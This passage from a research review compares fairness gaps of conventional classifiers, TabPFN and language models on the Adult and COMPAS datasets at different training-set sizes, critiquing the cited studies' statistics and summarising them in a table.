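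Shome and colleagues conclude that with enough data, models can avoid some of the bias in their training data. A simpler explanation for the weaker correlation is that large samples from the same dataset are nearly identical. In Adult, the difference between men and women in the share of high earners would vary between repetitions by about 0.013 with 10% of the training data and about 0.002 with all of it. When this difference hardly varies, it can't explain much of the variation in predictions, so the correlation falls even if the models are just as biased. The results don't show whether the gaps shrink, and they cover only the share of positive predictions, not error rates.

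*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that the gender gap in text classifiers was unstable with 10,000 or 20,000 examples, even when averaged across samples.

### Language models with few or no training rows

A language model can classify a person from a written description of a table row, even without labelled examples. Its prior comes from its training text, which, unlike TabPFN's synthetic tables, contains stereotypes as well as facts about occupations and incomes.

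Early tests of language models gave mixed results. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, compared language models with a CatBoost model that they trained on 50 rows and adjusted for fairness. They divided the lower of the two sexes' selection rates by the higher, so a score of 1 means parity. On the Adult dataset, CatBoost scored 0.57 with 76% accuracy, Llama 3 8B scored 0.78 with 77%, and Mistral 7B scored 0.36 with 83%. The language models' built-in knowledge therefore didn't have a consistent effect on parity. CatBoost was also a weak baseline, because always predicting a low income is about 75% accurate on Adult.

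Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, used a language model's knowledge more indirectly. For each person in Adult, they prompted the model to estimate the probability of a high income, and the probability of being a man or a woman given a high or a low income. From these estimates they calculated the probability of each of the four combinations of sex and income. They corrected the four probabilities using labelled training rows, then used the corrected probabilities as the only features of a small classifier with a fairness constraint.

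With fewer than 1,000 training rows, this classifier offered a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than one trained on the original 97 features. With more rows, it stopped improving and the classifier trained on the original features overtook it. With still more, the best results came from the language model's internal representations, which have thousands of dimensions. One would expect this pattern from a strong prior that helps when data are scarce but limits what the classifier can learn from more data.

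Xian and colleagues summarise accuracy and fairness in a single score, so their comparison across sizes doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from smaller gaps. They found that the results for true positive rates varied too much between runs to interpret. Adult is an old public dataset, so the language model may have seen parts of it during training.

Li and colleagues show how much a language model's prior can matter. They gave GPT-4o-mini either no examples or 16 random ones, and trained four kinds of conventional model on 80% of each dataset. The table gives equal opportunity gaps.

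| Model and labelled data | Accuracy, Adult | Gap by sex, Adult | Gap by race, Adult | Accuracy, COMPAS | Gap by race, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, all training rows | 85% | 0.096 | 0.077 | 65% | 0.236 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 77% | 0.179 | 0.161 | 64% | 0.778 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 16 random examples | 78% | 0.079 | 0.076 | 63% | 0.524 |

Without any examples from COMPAS, the language model was almost as accurate as conventional models trained on about 4,900 defendants, but its racial gap was more than three times as large. Giving the model examples reduced the gaps. More than half of random 16-row samples from Adult contain no high-earning woman and can't teach the model much about that group, so the examples probably changed its general tendency to predict high incomes.

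More capable models didn't necessarily have smaller gaps. Without examples, GPT-5 classified 83% of people in the Adult dataset correctly, but its gap between men and women was 0.316. Fine-tuning on all the training rows made language models competitive with conventional models but gave them no significant advantage in fairness.

Earlier studies of language models often reported smaller gaps because their test sets had equal numbers of each combination of group and label. When Li and colleagues replaced such test sets with random samples of the same size from Adult, the average equal opportunity gap rose by 50%. Noise explains this rise better than the more realistic mix of people, which is the cause they give. The mix shouldn't affect a true positive rate, which depends only on the positives within one group. But a balanced test set of 512 people has 128 high-earning women and a random one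 has about 18, so chance inflates the absolute gap much more in the random sample.

A model that can't do the task may have no gap. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that several language models given no examples performed at chance level on Adult and had negligible racial gaps. Adding examples raised accuracy and introduced a racial gap in every model, and how the examples were chosen affected the gap more than the choice of model did. A small gap with very few rows can therefore mean that the model can't yet tell high earners from low earners in any group.

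### Comparisons by model family and size

None of these studies varied only the number of rows from a small group while keeping the majority's rows fixed. The last column lists what else each study did not measure.

| Study and models | Rows | Measure | Finding | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: logistic regression, random forest, neural network, TabPFN | 303 to about 48,000; TabPFN's context at most 5,000 | Demographic parity and equalised odds gaps | With 500 rows of Adult, TabPFN had a smaller demographic parity gap in one experiment and a larger one than two conventional models in another | Uncertainty of the gaps; plain TabPFN with more than 5,000 context rows |
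| Schiffman: logistic regression, random forest, CatBoost, TabPFN | 1,000, 7,214 and 48,842 | Equal opportunity gap | No significant difference between models; adjusted thresholds mattered more on Adult | The same dataset at different sizes |
| Kenfack and colleagues, 2025: TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT | TabPFN contexts of 100 to 5,000 | Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps | TabPFN's gaps rose slightly up to about 700 rows, then levelled off | Conventional models at the same sizes |
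| Kenfack and colleagues, 2026: two foundation models and four conventional ones | About 3,500 to 12,000 | The same three gaps | Average equal opportunity gaps of 0.093 to 0.100 for all six | The same task at different sizes |
| Shome and colleagues: four conventional models | 10% to 100% of the training data | Differences and ratios in positive outcomes and predictions | Gaps in outcomes and in predictions became less correlated as rows increased | Error rates by group |
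| Cherepanova and colleagues: language models and CatBoost | 50 for CatBoost | Ratio of selection rates | Some language models came closer to parity than CatBoost, others less close | CatBoost with more rows |
| Xian and colleagues: classifiers using a language model's predictions, its representations or the original features | Below and above 1,000 | Combined score for accuracy and fairness | The language model's predictions worked best below 1,000 rows | Size of the gaps separately from accuracy |
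| Li and colleagues: language models and four conventional models | 0 or 16 examples, or the full training data | Demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates | Without examples, GPT-4o-mini had a very large racial gap on COMPAS | Conventional models with equally few rows |
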